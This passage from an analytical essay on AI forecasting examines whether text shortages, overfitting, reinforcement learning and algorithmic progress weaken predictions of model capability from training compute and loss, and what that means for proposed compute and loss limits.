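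Overfitting could make the result much worse. Nesov's plan has about half an active parameter per unique token, but nearly 16 total parameters. Chai and Xiong's measure of overfitting, (R − 1)N/U, is about 2 for the plan if only active parameters count and 62 if all do. In their experiments, every run that scored above 11.3 and had a single-epoch counterpart on the same text ended up worse than that counterpart. Xue and colleagues found that sparse models overfit according to their total parameters, but the one sparse model that Kim and colleagues tuned did no worse than a dense one. The plan depends on Kim and colleagues' result holding at a far larger scale.

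The size of the shortage is also uncertain. Nesov now prefers a ratio half as high for less sparse models. Halving the ratio here too would reduce the shortage to about 18-fold.

A larger model also costs more to run, which training compute doesn't measure. Nesov estimates that, compared with a model with 800 billion active parameters, processing input would cost about 100 times as much and producing output about 10 times as much. On the hardware he expects around 2029 or 2030, he estimates a price of about $25 per million input tokens and $125 per million output tokens, the same as Anthropic charges for Mythos.

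### Data in forecasts of an intelligence explosion

Some forecasts ask whether AI systems that improve their own algorithms could cause a very rapid rise in capability with little new hardware. According to Davidson, many such models turn on a single number:

r = growth rate of algorithmic efficiency / growth rate of inputs to AI research

If r is above 1, each improvement speeds up the next by more than diminishing returns slow it down, and progress accelerates. The ratio r doesn't include unique text, but that omission is not very serious here because hardware is nearly fixed, so training compute barely grows. At a fixed ratio of tokens to parameters, the amount of text each run needs barely grows either. A forecast that relies on ever-larger training runs is much more exposed to a text shortage.

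Text could still distort the estimate of r. Davidson describes a similar problem with methods that work better at larger scale. Suppose that a company's 2026 model, trained with 3×10^25 FLOP, performs as well as a 10^26 FLOP run with 2025 methods, so the company records a gain of about 3. If it used the 2026 methods with the 2025 budget of 10^25 FLOP, the result might match only a 2.5×10^25 FLOP run with the old methods, a gain of 2.5. The difference comes from the growth in compute, which would nearly stop in the scenario he is modelling.

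The numbers are invented for illustration. Davidson thinks the real distortion is small, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before compute has grown much. A company could run the same check for text by training with its new methods on last year's corpus. Any gain that disappeared would have come from more or better data. Without that check, a forecaster may credit algorithms with gains that depend on a supply of text that won't keep growing.

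### From held-out loss to test scores

So far the question has been whether compute determines loss. Forecasting what models can do also requires loss to predict capability in the same way whether the training text is repeated, synthetic or fresh.

Qin and colleagues tested this directly by plotting benchmark results against held-out loss for single-epoch, repeated and paraphrased runs with 14 million to 600 million parameters. They averaged accuracy over five tests of reading and common sense, including LAMBADA and HellaSwag. Models this small score close to chance on harder tests such as GSM8K and the programming test HumanEval, so for those they measured how well the model predicted the correct answer, in bits per byte.

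In both cases, all the runs fell on a single curve. The researchers conclude that held-out loss predicts capability regardless of how a model reached that loss. If that is right, a shortage of text affects capability only through its effect on loss, and equal-loss curves are also equal-capability curves.

The accuracy results are the stronger evidence, because the other measure is itself a kind of prediction loss and so should follow held-out loss closely. Kim and colleagues' models add some support, since those with lower loss generally made fewer errors on benchmarks that weren't used to choose the training methods.

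Yu and Xiong's results fit the common curve less well. They rewarded their generator for helping with instruction tasks, and it raised test accuracy much more than the fall in held-out loss would suggest. Qin and colleagues' paraphrases also included questions and answers, but those runs stayed on the curve. The curve therefore seems reliable for repetition and ordinary paraphrasing, but less reliable when a developer optimises synthetic text for particular skills.

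An average over tests can also hide differences between skills. *Compute Optimal Scaling of Skills* (2025) looks for these differences by finding, at each compute budget, the balance of parameters and tokens that gives the lowest loss on data for one skill. It calls a skill data-hungry if this balance has more tokens than the best balance for general loss, and capacity-hungry if it has more parameters. Questions about factual knowledge were capacity-hungry, and code was data-hungry.

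How a developer makes up for a shortage of text could therefore affect what the model is good at. Nesov's plan uses a larger model and processes fewer tokens, so it should suit factual knowledge better than code. But the extra parameters can only store facts that the corpus contains, and the experiments did not test repeated text.

### Equal loss, unequal ability

Reinforcement learning weakens the link between loss and capability much more, because pretraining loss doesn't reflect its effects at all. According to oaoage's *Anthropic の研究* (2026), a Japanese summary of Kaplan's December article, Anthropic illustrated this with several pairs of models that have similar losses but different scores on AECI, a capability index.

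| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | about 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | about 0.876 | 137 |

OpenAI trained o1 and o3 with much more reinforcement learning than GPT-4o and GPT-4.5. The loss fell by 0.028 and the index rose by 10 points from GPT-4o to GPT-4.5, while the index rose by 15.5 points from GPT-4o to o1 with no change in loss. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet also had nearly equal losses, and scored 130, 133 and 140 on the index.

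These examples show that pretraining compute and loss are no longer enough to predict capability. They don't show that capability has stopped depending on compute, because reinforcement learning uses compute too. A full account would also have to include the compute used for reinforcement learning and the supply of problems with checkable answers, which can run short just as text can.

In *Perplexity and Intelligence*, Jakub Pachocki (2026), OpenAI's chief scientist, argues that most of a model's intelligence comes from learning to predict a very large corpus, and that other methods mainly make use of it. He proposes that developers use perplexity as a shared measure of progress and as part of a common limit on how far they advance their models before they can monitor them well enough.

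Kaplan objects that a limit on loss would miss gains from reinforcement learning and push developers towards it, which could be more dangerous. He also objects, according to oaoage, that developers can shift the measured loss by changing how they train or how they format the test. A shortage of text would also push developers towards reinforcement learning, since those who can't lower pretraining loss any further still have compute to use.

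Comparing losses between companies is also difficult. Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but*, points out that Anthropic's models split text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers the loss per token. If one tokenizer produces 30% more tokens from the same text, a model that predicts the text equally well will have a 23% lower loss per token. Measuring loss in bits per byte removes this problem, but companies would still have to agree on a test set.

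OpenAI's published losses give some evidence on whether scarce text is already slowing pretraining. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) analyses 13 of the company's models since GPT-3.5, all tested on the same code from OpenAI's codebase. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, roughly seven times as fast.

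If a shortage of data had become the main constraint, the opposite would be more likely. But the test covers only code. A company can produce a great deal of new code and check it by running it, so the trend is weak evidence about prose or factual knowledge. It also doesn't separate the effects of larger models, better methods and better data.

### What algorithmic progress implies

Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent gains in capability poses a wider problem for forecasts based on compute. Sam McCandlish, another Anthropic co-founder, made the same point on the day the article appeared. He wrote that more efficient training lets models become more capable with the same compute or less (自由時報, *AI變強不必一味堆晶片！Anthropic揭Claude進步關鍵在演算法*, 2026).

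Most of the Claude models released in 2026 used at most a few times the estimated training compute of GPT-4, which came out in 2023, yet they are far more capable. The increase in physical compute is too small to explain the difference. Forecasters can explain it with effective compute, which is physical compute times a multiplier for algorithmic progress, but only because they infer the multiplier from the capability they are trying to explain. To predict the next model's capability, they have to assume that the multiplier will keep growing at its past rate.

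Whether capability remains a function of compute depends partly on what "algorithms" covers. Better filtering, rephrased text and reinforcement learning all improve a model without adding much to the size of a training run, so they can look like algorithmic progress. But some of them draw on limited supplies of good text or checkable problems. Kaplan's statement could therefore be true whether progress needs little new data or depends on steadily better data.

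Governments that want to limit AI through compute face the same uncertainty. backslashN argues that frontier models trained with less than 10^26 FLOP are a bad sign for proposed international agreements that rely on monitoring large computing clusters, because developers outside those clusters may soon have enough compute to build dangerous systems. Even if the strongest models used more, as Nesov suspects, a cap on training compute would still leave large differences in capability between developers with better methods or larger private corpora and those without.
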